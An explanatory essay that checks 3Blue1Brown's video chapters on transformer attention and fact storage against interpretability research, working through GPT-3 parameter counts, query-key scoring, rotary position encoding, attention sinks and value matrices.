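# 3Blue1Brown's account of attention and fact storage in transformers, checked against the research

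## The three chapters and the network they describe

Grant Sanderson publishes animated explanations of mathematics on his YouTube channel, 3Blue1Brown. In 2024 he added three chapters on transformers to the channel's series about neural networks. The transformer is the kind of network behind ChatGPT and other large language models, which take in text and give a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Much of Sanderson's explanation relies on two examples. The first, a sentence about a fluffy blue creature, shows how the words around a noun can change what the network represents at that noun. The second, that Michael Jordan plays basketball, shows how a network might store a fact about the world.

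Chapter 5 of the series, which came out on 1 April 2024, describes the whole network. Chapter 6, on attention, followed six days later, and chapter 7, on the storage of facts, on 31 August. Justin Sun adapted each video into a written lesson: Sanderson and Sun's *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs* (2024), *Attention in transformers, step-by-step* (2024) and *How might LLMs store facts* (2024). The lessons also include corrections. In the one on facts, Sanderson withdraws the result of a demonstration in the video because of a mistake in his code. Older references use the titles *But what is a GPT?* for chapter 5 and *Visualizing Attention, a Transformer's Heart* for chapter 6. Both titles appear on the channel's series page, 3Blue1Brown's *Neural Networks*.

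At the end of chapter 7, Sanderson and Sun announce a next chapter on training. They planned to cover the cost function for language models (the measure of error that training reduces), fine-tuning with human feedback, and scaling laws, which describe how models improve as they grow. No chapter of that scope seems to have appeared by mid-October 2026, when the newest lesson on the 3Blue1Brown home page was about the future of mathematics, but other lessons cover parts of the plan. Sanderson and Sun's short lesson *Large Language Models explained briefly* (November 2024) gives a few paragraphs to pre-training, in which a model practises prediction on huge amounts of text, and to the later stage in which workers flag bad answers. In April 2026 Sanderson set out to explain cross-entropy, the cost function of pre-training. His letter *Reinventing Entropy* describes how that one video grew into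 a three-part series on information theory. The second part, *But what is Cross-Entropy?* (2026), now follows chapter 7 in the order of lessons.

The missing chapter leaves a gap in the argument. Chapters 6 and 7 show what a network could do if its internal numbers had certain values, but not whether training would produce those values. We can only find that out by studying trained models.

The chapters have reached a lot of people. A few days after chapter 6 came out, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that the channel had over 6 million subscribers and called the chapter "by far the clearest explanation I've seen of the topic anywhere" (*Attention in transformers, visually explained*, 2024). Kasner and Dušek (2026), in *AnimatedLLM*, list the chapter 5 video among the materials lay people use to learn how language models work, though they note that viewers can't interact with it.

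Some of those viewers go on to do research. Chapter 7 opens with a study of athletes and their sports that researchers at Google DeepMind posted in December 2023, and it closes with links to Anthropic's work on interpretability, the attempt to find out what goes on inside trained networks. The DeepMind write-up now includes a greeting to readers who come from 3Blue1Brown, and one of the researchers later joked that a mention in the video was the best impact the work could have had. At least one AI safety course also assigns the series. The Brown AI Safety Team's *BAIST Technical Program Syllabus Fall 2024* lists it among the introductory material, with the note that "all except Chapter 7 are useful". Chapter 7 here is presumably the chapter on facts. The syllabus gives no reason, so the note may reflect doubts about the content or just the needs of the course.

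It matters to people on that path whether each claim in the chapters is true of the architecture by definition, found in trained models, assumed to simplify a teaching example, or contradicted by research or arithmetic. Claims of the first kind are true because engineers built the network that way, while findings about trained models could have turned out differently. Sanderson often says which kind of claim he is making. In chapter 6, Sanderson and Sun call the example of adjectives updating nouns "made up", and chapter 7 has a heading for its assumptions.

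### From text to vectors

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters or weights. They start out random, and training gradually changes them to improve the network's predictions. Nearly all of them are in matrices (rectangular grids of numbers), and most of the calculation is multiplying vectors (lists of numbers) by those matrices.

To turn text into vectors, a program first cuts it into tokens, each a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Sanderson and Sun show a sentence in which "cleverest" is split into three tokens, "cle", "ve" and "rest", and then treat every token as a whole word for convenience, a simplification that does little harm. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, called its embedding, which the network looks up in a large table. The look-up ignores context, so "model" gets the same entry in "fashion model" as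 in "machine learning model". The starting vector also encodes the token's position in the text.

Much of what happens next depends on one operation, the dot product. It multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results:

a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ = |a| |b| cos θ

Here |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors and θ is the angle between them. The dot product of (2, 1) with (3, 1), which points roughly the same way, is 7. With (−1, 2), which is at a right angle to (2, 1), it is 0, and with (−3, −1) it is −7. Sanderson therefore treats the dot product as a measure of how well two vectors align. This is right about the sign, but the size also depends on length, so a long vector that aligns badly can give a larger dot product than a short one that aligns well.

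The dot product is useful for reading a vector if directions in the space have meanings, which nobody designs. Sanderson's evidence that they do comes from experiments with a simple word-vector model, which keeps one fixed vector per word. He subtracted the vector for "cat" from the vector for "cats" to get a candidate direction for plurality. Plural nouns consistently had higher dot products with it than singular ones, and the dot products for "one", "two", "three" and "four" rose in that order. Adding "Italy" minus "Germany" to "Hitler" gave a vector very close to "Mussolini". The textbook example, in which adding "woman" minus "man" to "king" should give "queen", worked less well. In his model "queen" lay some way off, and he found that words for family relations illustrate the idea better.

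These are findings about a trained model, and Sanderson deserves credit for reporting the poor fit. But he tried only a handful of words, and the model was of a much simpler kind than GPT-3. The claim that vectors inside a transformer also have meaningful directions needs separate evidence.

### Through the layers to a prediction

Once every token has a vector, the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "model" can take up something from "fashion". The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each vector separately, by the same calculation for all of them. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. It computes a change and adds it:

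x′ = x + attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Researchers call the running vector x the residual stream. The chapters call it an "embedding" throughout, which can mislead because after a few layers it may hold much more than the token it started from. Sanderson and Sun imagine the vector for "king" being changed step by step until it encodes a king of Scotland who murdered his predecessor and whose story is told in Shakespearean language. The architecture by definition updates the vector through addition, and the king example illustrates what this permits.

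Like the chapters, the formulas omit one step. GPT-3 normalizes the vector, bringing its entries to a standard scale, before each block processes it.

The model makes its prediction from the last vector alone. In chapter 6, Sanderson and Sun give the example of a mystery novel that breaks off at "Therefore the murderer was". The last vector starts as the embedding of "was", so for the model to name the murderer, everything relevant in the book must have reached that vector by the last layer. This holds for any transformer of this type, whatever it has learned.

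A final matrix, the unembedding matrix, turns the last vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The scores, or logits, can be any numbers, positive or negative, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + …)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i. The results are all positive and add up to 1. The temperature T is 1 in the plain version. Raising it evens out the probabilities, and lowering it towards 0 gives nearly all the probability to the token with the top score. To write text, the program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the calculation again.

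During training, the model also uses each of the other vectors in the last layer to predict the token that comes right after that vector's position, so a single sentence provides many training examples.

### Counting GPT-3's parameters

Across the three chapters, Sanderson keeps a running count of the parameters of GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The paper gives the dimensions he needs. Each vector has 12,288 entries. There are 96 layers, and each attention block has 96 heads, which compute attention in parallel. Each head has four matrices that map between the 12,288-entry vectors and a 128-dimensional space. Each MLP has one matrix that expands the vector fourfold, to 49,152 entries, and another that shrinks it back to 12,288. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

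| Part | Arithmetic | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 50,257 × 12,288 | 617,558,016 |
| Attention | 4 × 128 × 12,288 × 96 heads × 96 layers | 57,982,058,496 |
| MLPs | 2 × 49,152 × 12,288 × 96 layers | 115,964,116,992 |
| Unembedding | 50,257 × 12,288 | 617,558,016 |
| Total | | 175,181,291,520 |

Attention has about 58 billion parameters and the MLPs have about 116 billion, about two thirds of the network. The total matches the 175 billion in the paper. Early in chapter 7, Sanderson and Sun note that most of the parameters are in the MLPs, then turn immediately to the idea that MLPs offer extra room for facts. The two-thirds share follows from the choice to make each MLP four times as wide as the vector. Because 96 × 128 equals 12,288, attention takes 4 × 12,288² parameters a layer, while an MLP of that width takes 8 × 12,288². Sanderson says there is no specific reason for the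 factor of four, except that clean multiples suit the hardware. The parameter count measures how much room the MLPs have, but not what training puts there.

One line of the table is probably wrong. The chapters count separate matrices for embedding and unembedding, but a blog post that rebuilds the same count, *How does GPT-3 spend its 175B parameters*, treats GPT-3 as using one matrix for both. It is hard to tell which is right from the full model, since both counts round to 175 billion. The difference is easier to see in the smallest model in the *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* table, which has 12 layers, 768 dimensions and 125 million parameters. Its layers come to about 85 million (12 × 12 × 768²), one matrix of 50,257 × 768 adds 39 million, and position vectors add 1.6 million, for a total of about 125 million. A second matrix would bring the total to 164 million. If the full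 model also uses a single matrix, the chapters overcount by 0.6 billion, about a third of one percent.

Chapter 7 contains a smaller slip. Sanderson and Sun put the normalization parameters at roughly 49,000 for the whole network. That number is 4 × 12,288, which looks like the count for one layer. Each layer has one normalization before attention and one before the MLP, each with a scale and a shift for every dimension. The total for 96 layers and the last normalization before the unembedding is about 4.7 million. That is still under 0.003 percent of the network's parameters, so Sanderson is right to call it a trivial part of the total.

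GPT-3 also differs from the network in the chapters in how its attention works. Its layers alternate between dense attention, in which a token can draw on everything before it, and sparse, banded attention, in which it can draw on only part of the earlier text. The full grid of connections between words that Sanderson draws in chapter 6 therefore fits only every other layer of GPT-3. His parameter count is unaffected because the matrices are the same size in both kinds of layer.

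## How queries and keys choose which words matter

Chapter 6 follows one attention head through the sentence "A fluffy blue creature roamed the verdant forest". In Sanderson and Sun's example, the head's only job is to change each noun's vector to reflect the adjectives that describe it. They acknowledge that they made this job up and that the behaviour of a real head is much harder to work out. But real heads do the same calculation with different numbers, so the example is a fair guide to how attention works even if no head does exactly this.

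### From vectors to weights

A head has a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K. Each takes a token's vector x and produces a much shorter one, with 128 entries in GPT-3:

q = W_Q x and k = W_K x

Sanderson and Sun describe the query of "creature" as a question, whether any adjectives sit in front of it, and the keys of "fluffy" and "blue" as possible answers. The network itself only compares lists of numbers. It takes the dot product of the query of token i with the key of token j, and divides by the square root of 128, which is about 11.3:

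sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √128

The table below gives four example dot products for "creature". Softmax, which also produces the final probabilities, turns the scaled dot products into weights.

| Token | Dot product with the query of "creature" | Divided by √128 | e to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| fluffy | 45.3 | 4 | 54.6 | 0.48 |
| blue | 45.3 | 4 | 54.6 | 0.48 |
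| creature | 11.3 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.02 |

The exponentials add up to about 112.9, and each token's weight is its exponential divided by that total. The head adds the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors to the vector of "creature", and nearly all of that sum comes from the two adjectives.

The weights depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 10, 14, 14 and 11 would give exactly the same weights. The score for "fluffy" is 3 higher than the score for "creature", so its weight is about 20 times as large, since e³ is about 20.

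The last four words of the sentence are missing from the table because GPT-type models mask them. Before softmax, the program sets the score of every later token to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so those tokens get no weight, and the remaining weights still add up to 1. "Verdant" is also an adjective, and without the mask its key would match the query of "creature" just as well as the key of "fluffy" does.

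The mask is needed because these models train on every position of a text at once. If "creature" could draw on "roamed", the model would already have the word it should predict. Sanderson and Sun add that masking matters less when the model runs as a chatbot. It is still useful there because nothing computed for a token depends on later tokens, so software can store the keys and values of the text so far and reuse them for each new word.

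Masking also makes the example depend on English word order. In "the creature was fluffy", "fluffy" comes after "creature", so no head in any layer can move information from "fluffy" into the vector of "creature". The model can still use the information, because the vector of "fluffy" can draw on "creature" and any later token can draw on both. In French, most adjectives follow their nouns, so a noun's vector could rarely take in information from its adjectives.

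### Which word attends to which

Sanderson and Sun write that, in machine learning terms, "fluffy" attends to "creature" when the key of "fluffy" matches the query of "creature". Researchers use the word the other way round. The token with the query attends to the token with the key, so "creature" attends to "fluffy". Purdue University's *Notebook 1*, a set of teaching notes, describes the query as the token asking "who should I pay attention to?" In the usual sense, the chapter's phrase would mean that an earlier token draws on a later one, which the mask prevents.

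The slip affects none of the calculations, and the chapter correctly describes the query, the weights and the movement of information. The mix-up is easy to understand because attention points back from "creature" to "fluffy" while information moves forward from "fluffy" to "creature". But a viewer who applies the chapter's usage to research papers will read the direction of attention in their results backwards.

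The grid's layout also differs. The chapter puts queries along the top and applies softmax to each column, while most papers, and the Purdue notes, put queries down the side and apply it to each row. The numbers are the same with rows and columns swapped, which is why the chapter writes the dot products as KᵀQ while the original formula has QKᵀ.

### The reason for dividing by √128

Sanderson and Sun say that the division helps with "numerical stability", which usually means avoiding the rounding errors and overflow that computers can produce with very small or very large numbers. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues give a different reason. They suspected that large dot products push softmax into a region where its gradients are extremely small. A gradient measures how much a result changes when one of the numbers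 used to compute it changes slightly, and training uses gradients to adjust the parameters.

"Attention Is All You Need" bases its argument about the size of dot products on the assumption that the entries of the query and the key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Under that assumption, a dot product over 128 entries has mean 0 and variance 128, so its typical size is √128, or about 11.3. The typical gap between two tokens' dot products with the same query is larger, about 16.

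Softmax turns a gap of 16 between two tokens into weights of about 0.9999999 and 0.0000001. The derivative of a weight a with respect to its own score is a(1 − a), which here is about one ten-millionth. Small changes to the matrices would have almost no effect on the weights, so training would have very little gradient to learn from. After the division, the typical gap is about 1.4, which gives weights of about 0.80 and 0.20 and a derivative of 0.16, more than a million times larger.

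The division also keeps small differences between dot products from becoming large differences in weight. Suppose the dot product for "blue" were 43.3 instead of 45.3. Without scaling, "fluffy" would get about 0.88 of the weight the two adjectives share, and "blue" would get 0.12. With scaling, they would get 0.54 and 0.46.

Vaswani and colleagues offer the gradient argument as a suspicion, and their evidence is indirect. Earlier work had found that unscaled dot products did worse than another form of attention when the vectors were long. The division doesn't restrict what a head can learn, because training could cancel it by making the entries of W_Q 11.3 times larger. It does change where training starts and how easily the head begins to learn. Sanderson's phrase "numerical stability" is defensible if it means stable training, but it leaves out the mechanism. The division isn't needed to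 prevent overflow, since software can subtract the largest score from every score before taking exponentials without changing the attention weights.

### Why a query has no meaning of its own

In the chapter, W_Q sends nouns to a certain direction in the 128-dimensional space, and this direction somehow encodes a search for adjectives. That might suggest that someone could find the direction in a trained model and read off what the head is searching for. This doesn't work, because the query only ever affects the network through its dot products with keys. Writing out the score shows why:

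sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ / √128

A head's query and key matrices affect where it attends only through their product, and many different pairs of matrices give the same product. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), an attempt at Anthropic to reverse-engineer small transformers, uses the product to compute the attention pattern in one step, without queries or keys. Elhage and colleagues call this approach "horribly inefficient". For one head in GPT-3, the product is a square matrix with about 151 million entries, while the two separate matrices have 3.1 million in total.

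The query (2, 1) and the key (3, 1) have a dot product of 7. Suppose we add every key's second entry to its first and subtract every query's first entry from its second. The key becomes (4, 1), the query becomes (2, −1), and their dot product is 8 − 1, which is still 7. The query now points in a different direction, but the network behaves exactly as it did. More generally, for any invertible matrix M, replacing W_K with M W_K and W_Q with (M⁻¹)ᵀ W_Q leaves every score unchanged.

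So "are there any adjectives in front of me?" can at best describe a query together with the keys that match it. The freedom to change both matrices without changing the scores can also mislead researchers. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which someone multiplies a head's query matrix by a number and divides its key matrix by the same number. The scores stay the same, but one matrix's gradient grows and the other's shrinks. A method that ranks heads by the size of those gradients can therefore rank them differently even though the network computes the same thing.

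### How position enters the score

The chapter doesn't discuss what happens at "forest" in the sentence about the creature. "Forest" is also a noun, and it comes after all three adjectives. Suppose its query works like that of "creature", with a score of 4 for each adjective, 1 for each noun and 0 for everything else. "Fluffy", "blue" and "verdant" would then get weights of about 0.32 each, and "forest" would be updated as if all three described it. The head therefore also has to give more weight to the adjectives that belong to the noun, and the simplest way to do that here is by distance. Adding 3 to the score of the word directly before "forest" would raise the weight of "verdant" to about 0.90.

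That requires the scores to depend on position. Sanderson and Sun say the starting vector already encodes position, which is true of both GPT-3 and the original transformer. Vaswani and colleagues added sine and cosine values to each embedding, with different values for each position. They also tried letting the model learn its position vectors, and the results were nearly identical. Either way, position is part of x, so W_Q and W_K can use it like any other information in the vector.

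Many newer models use rotary position encoding, which Jianlin Su and colleagues proposed in 2021. Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, call it a core component of modern transformers. The model looks up the token's vector, computes the query and key from it, and then rotates both to encode position (*Translution*, 2025), so the method adds nothing to the embedding itself.

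For a head with 128 dimensions, the method splits each query and key into 64 pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point in a plane. It rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position, faster for some pairs and slower for others. A rotation leaves the length of a vector unchanged, as *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) notes, and when a rotated query meets a rotated key, only the difference between their positions affects the dot product:

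sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ R(i − j) W_K xⱼ / √128

R(i − j) is the rotation for the distance between the tokens. Suppose a head matches nouns with adjectives entirely in one pair, which gives a score of 4 before any rotation and rotates by 10 degrees per token. "Verdant" is one token away from "forest", "blue" is five away and "fluffy" six. Their scores become 4 times the cosine of 10, 50 and 60 degrees, or 3.9, 2.6 and 2.0, so "verdant" now has the highest score. "Creature" has both of its adjectives close by, with scores of 3.9 for "blue" and 3.8 for "fluffy", so it still attends to both.

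In a model of this kind, Sanderson's remark about embeddings is no longer true, because the starting vector for "creature" is the same wherever the word appears. The mask gives each token a different set of tokens to draw on, so vectors in later layers may still gain some information about position.

Rotary encoding also limits how queries and keys can be rewritten. The rotation sits between W_Q and W_K, so changes to the two matrices cancel only if they are compatible with every rotation. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) finds that, for a head with 128 dimensions, this reduces the numbers that can be chosen freely from 128², or 16,384, to 128. These are one rotation and one rescaling for each of the 64 pairs of dimensions. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) reaches the same restricted set of changes and argues that the restriction lets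 attention with rotary encoding represent a strictly larger class of functions than attention without it. A query still has meaning only in relation to its keys, but it now matters which pair of dimensions carries the match, because each pair rotates at its own speed.

The score at distance zero is just the old one, so a head can be split into a part that ignores position and a part that depends on it. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026), a short workshop paper, compares the size of the two parts using only the matrices. In four models with between 135 million and 7 billion parameters, induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before, had an unusually small position-dependent part (rank correlations from −0.55 to −0.74). The measure shows how strongly a head could respond to position, though the head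 may not use all of that capacity. But if the position-dependent part were zero at every distance, the head could not score "verdant" higher than "fluffy" for being closer.

### What trained heads do

The best-known early search for grammatical heads used BERT, a model that Google researchers released in 2018. BERT learned by filling in hidden words, so it has no mask against later tokens and each word can draw on both sides of the sentence. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues tested all 144 heads of the smaller version on newspaper sentences with hand-labelled grammar. For each word, they found the other word that the head gave the most weight, and counted how often the two had a given grammatical relation.

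One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8 percent accuracy, compared with 40.0 percent for a rule that always picked the word at the best fixed distance. Another linked words like "the" to their nouns with 94.3 percent accuracy, compared with 51.7 percent for this kind of rule. Nobody had trained BERT on grammar, so this is good evidence that heads can pick up something like the relations in Sanderson's example. However, no single head was good at grammar in general, and Clark and colleagues stress that for many relations the heads only slightly beat the simple rule.

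Adjectives were among the weaker cases. The best head matched adjectives with their nouns 75.6 percent of the time, but always choosing the next word was right 68.3 percent of the time. The same head was also the best at linking auxiliary verbs to main verbs, so it wasn't specific to adjectives. In this head the adjective attended to the noun, while in the chapter the noun attends to the adjective. A GPT-type model can't do what this head did in "fluffy blue creature" because the noun comes after the adjectives.

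The test may have favoured that direction. It counts only the most-attended word, and an adjective usually has one noun while a noun can have several adjectives. A head that worked like the chapter's, splitting its weight evenly between "fluffy" and "blue", could get credit for at most one of them. So the study neither confirms nor rules out a head like Sanderson's in a GPT-type model.

A head could also produce much of the fluffy-creature pattern by attending to the previous token, without using any grammar. Clark and colleagues found four heads in BERT that put more than half of their attention on the previous token. In a paper on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Elhage and colleagues describe a head in a one-layer model that attends to either the current token or the one before. Such a head would move information from "blue" into "creature", but it would also move information from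 "the" into "creature" in "the creature". Anyone who looked only at sentences full of adjectives could mistake it for a head that looks for adjectives.

The later work at Anthropic tries to explain the scores themselves. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the fact that a score depends on the product of the query and key matrices and on the two tokens' vectors. They use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few active features, each of which usually has a recognisable meaning. If the vector at each of the two positions is such a sum, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

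score = Σ (strength of f at i) × (strength of g at j) × fᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K g, plus terms for biases and for what the features miss

Here f runs over the features at the query position and g over those at the key position, and the constant divisor is left out. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features produced the score. This addresses why "creature" would attend to "fluffy" much more directly than Clark's test does.

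In one case, Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, whether the colour of a banana is yellow. They found one group of heads in which yellow features on the query side and banana features on the key side raised the attention score, while red and banana features lowered it. In a second group, these effects were reversed. When they weakened a yellow feature on the query side and strengthened a red one, attention from the colour word to "banana" fell in the first group and rose in the second, and the model's answer changed from yes to no.

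As in the chapter, these heads compare a noun with a description, but they check whether the two fit together, and their output helps the model judge whether a statement is right or wrong. The researchers changed the features and saw the answer change, which is stronger evidence than a correlation between attention and grammar, but it comes from a small number of prompts.

A score can also have several causes. When Haiku completed a passage about "Aunt Mary Sue", one match between features involved the name Mary, and an independent match involved the names of aunts and uncles in general. The method explains each score separately, but a weight depends on all the scores competing in the softmax, and Kamath and colleagues say they can't yet identify the important competition automatically. They also leave out the effect of position in these examples. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions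 Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) reach a similar account with a different method. They look for small subspaces shared by queries and keys, and find that high scores arise when features align within them.

Some heads have jobs that are hard to guess from a single example. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined heads of Claude Haiku 3.5 across a wide range of text. One early head helps the model keep track of line lengths by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also connects the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two parts of a year, attending from "776" to "1" in 1776. For unknown reasons, it connects the parts of a year strongly only for years up to 1986. Sanderson and Sun suggest in passing that W_Q might do something else with words that aren't nouns, and a trained head can combine unrelated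 jobs in that way, as this one does.

Another head in the study gives higher scores to mismatches than to matches. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to a country, though one is in another country. In 98 percent of cases, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with a mean cosine of 0.17. After the query and key matrices are applied, the mean cosine is −0.47. The matrices turn similarity into a low score, so a head can use alignment between query and key to find what doesn't belong.

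### Where the weight goes when nothing matches

Softmax gives every token weights that add up to 1, even when the head can do nothing useful for that token. No adjective modifies "roamed", for example, but it must still attend to some token. Trained models often put this spare weight on a token that has little to do with the sentence.

BERT uses a marker, [SEP], to separate pieces of text. Clark and colleagues found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to these markers. If attention were spread evenly, a token that occurs twice in 128 would get about 1/64 of it. In the head that links direct objects to verbs, words that aren't nouns mostly attended to [SEP]. From layer 5 on, small changes in attention to [SEP] had very little effect on BERT's predictions. The researchers cautiously concluded that a head attends to [SEP] when the head's function doesn't apply.

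GPT-type models tend to put much of their attention on the first token of the text. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They were trying to run models on very long texts while storing only the most recent keys and values. Predictions collapsed once the first few tokens dropped out of storage, and recovered when the researchers kept them along with the recent ones. Replacing the first tokens with line breaks worked almost as well, so the effect could not have depended on the original words.

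In the example, "a" would be the natural sink. Suppose it has a score of 3 for every query. For "creature", the weight on "a" would rise to 0.15, and "fluffy" and "blue" would keep 0.41 each. For "roamed", where all the other words score 0, "a" would take 0.83. If "a" were removed, the weights on the other four words would rise from about 0.04 each to 0.25 each, and the head would write a mixture of all of them into "roamed". The model can therefore need a token that carries almost no information.

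Luger and colleagues want to know how often heads use this competition to follow a rule of the form "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B". So far they have studied attention between one pair of tokens at a time, which can't show whether a head follows such a rule.

### Reading weights as relevance

Sanderson and Sun write that after softmax, it is safe to think of the weights as showing how relevant each word is to the word being updated. Attention sinks already make this doubtful. The word "a" took 0.83 of the weight for "roamed", but it would be strange to call it the most relevant word for that reason.

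Researchers had already debated whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, mostly using older networks. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. The attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changed when the word was removed. Jain and Wallace could also find very different sets of weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, and they argued that neither set could therefore be the reason for it.

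Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They objected that Jain and Wallace had picked new attention weights for one example at a time, after training, whereas a real model computes its weights for every text from the same parameters. They found it harder to train a whole model to make the same predictions with different attention. On some of the datasets, models with fixed, equal weights did about as well as the originals, so those tasks didn't need attention and were of little use for testing whether it explains predictions. They also argued that an explanation can be plausible and useful without being the only one possible.

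The disagreement is partly about what an explanation should do. Attention weights may sometimes be good enough to give a reader a plausible account of a decision. Jain and Wallace's objection is stronger if an explanation should identify what caused the output. In that case, the weights need support from experiments that change something inside the model, like the banana experiment. Neither paper settles the question for transformers, which have many heads in many layers and whose vectors keep mixing information from different words.

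Another, simpler objection for transformers is that a head takes from each token the weight multiplied by the token's value vector, so a large weight on a very short vector contributes little. Goro Kobayashi and colleagues, in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), measured the length of the weighted vectors in BERT. The vectors for [SEP] were so short that the markers contributed little despite their large weights. This agrees with Clark's finding that small changes in those weights hardly matter, and it explains how a sink can absorb weight with little effect on the head's output. The length of the weighted vector is a better guide than the weight alone, though it doesn't show whether later layers use what the head has added.

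Each attention weight is also assigned to a position, and by the middle layers the vector at that position may hold much more than the word printed there. In one text about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues saw a head attend from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia into the vector at "a", and the later head was responding to the mismatch between the two countries. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

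## How values move information between words

The attention weights determine how much "creature" draws from each earlier word. What it receives depends on another matrix, the value matrix, which turns each token's vector x into a value vector v. In Sanderson and Sun's description, the value vector is what a word should add to another word's vector if it is relevant to that word. The head multiplies each value vector by the token's attention weight a, sums the results, and adds the sum to the receiving token:

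xᵢ′ = xᵢ + aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢᵢvᵢ

### Carrying "fluffy" into "creature"

Suppose vectors have three entries instead of 12,288, and each entry has a plain meaning. The first measures how strongly a token represents a living thing, the second softness, and the third blueness. Suppose also that the value map drops the first entry and doubles the other two.

| Token | Vector | Value vector | Attention weight |
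|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0.01 |
| fluffy | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 4, 0) | 0.48 |
| blue | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 4) | 0.48 |
| creature | (3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0.02 |

The weights come from the earlier example of queries and keys. The weighted sum is 0.48 × (0, 4, 0) + 0.48 × (0, 0, 4), or (0, 1.92, 1.92). Adding it to the vector of "creature" gives (3, 1.92, 1.92), which still stands for a living thing, but now one that is soft and blue.

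Because the weights add up to 1, the head takes a weighted average of the value vectors. In "a fluffy creature", with the same scores, "fluffy" would get a weight of 0.94 and the softness entry would reach about 3.7. Adding "blue" to the phrase cuts that entry by about half. Repeating "fluffy" instead would raise it only slightly, to about 3.9.

The value vector of "fluffy" is also the same whichever word receives it. Elhage and colleagues stress that which tokens a head moves information from is separate from what information it moves. If the attention weights are equal, a head adds the same vector from "blue" to "mood" as to "creature", so other heads or later layers would have to register that "blue" doesn't describe a colour in "blue mood".

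Elhage and colleagues found errors caused by this separation in a model with a single attention layer. If one head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because the information it takes from "keep" in both cases raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay".

### Two small matrices instead of one large one

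A full value matrix for one head of GPT-3 would have 12,288 × 12,288 entries, about 151 million. With 96 heads in each of 96 layers, the value matrices alone would have 1.39 trillion parameters, about eight times as many as the whole model. GPT-3 therefore uses two smaller matrices per head, which Sanderson and Sun call "value down" and "value up", though they say these aren't the usual names. Value down shrinks the vector from 12,288 entries to 128, and value up expands the result back to 12,288. Together they have 3.1 million parameters, one forty-eighth as many as the full matrix.

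In the small example, "value down" could keep only the second and third entries, so that "fluffy" becomes (2, 0). "Value up" would then double both numbers and put a 0 in front, which gives (0, 4, 0) as before.

The split limits the rank of the map, which is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. The map in the example has rank 2. For a head in GPT-3 the rank is at most 128, so everything the head writes lies in a space of at most 128 dimensions, and the head ignores at least 12,160 independent directions in the incoming vector. A head can pass on that something is fluffy or blue, but not everything the vector holds. The limit applies to each head separately, so the 96 heads of one layer could together still read and write all 12,288 dimensions (96 × 128).

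### What the papers call these matrices

Sanderson and Sun warn that most papers write this step in a more confusing way. They promise an explanation in the written lesson but never give it there, while the video has a part called "The output matrix". The names correspond as follows.

| In the chapter | In most papers | Size in GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| "Value down" of one head | The head's value matrix, W_V | 128 × 12,288 |
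| "Value up" of one head | The head's block of the output matrix | 12,288 × 128 |
| All 96 "value up" matrices of a layer, side by side | The output matrix, W_O | 12,288 × 12,288 |

A layer's output matrix has 151 million entries, as many as the full value matrix that GPT-3 doesn't use. But all 96 heads in the layer share the output matrix's entries, while each head would need its own full value matrix.

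"Value vector" also changes its meaning. In the papers it is the short vector with 128 entries. The head takes the weighted sum of these short vectors first and expands the result afterwards, whereas the chapter expands every vector first. Matrix multiplication gives the same answer either way:

a₁(W_O W_V x₁) + a₂(W_O W_V x₂) = W_O(a₁W_V x₁ + a₂W_V x₂)

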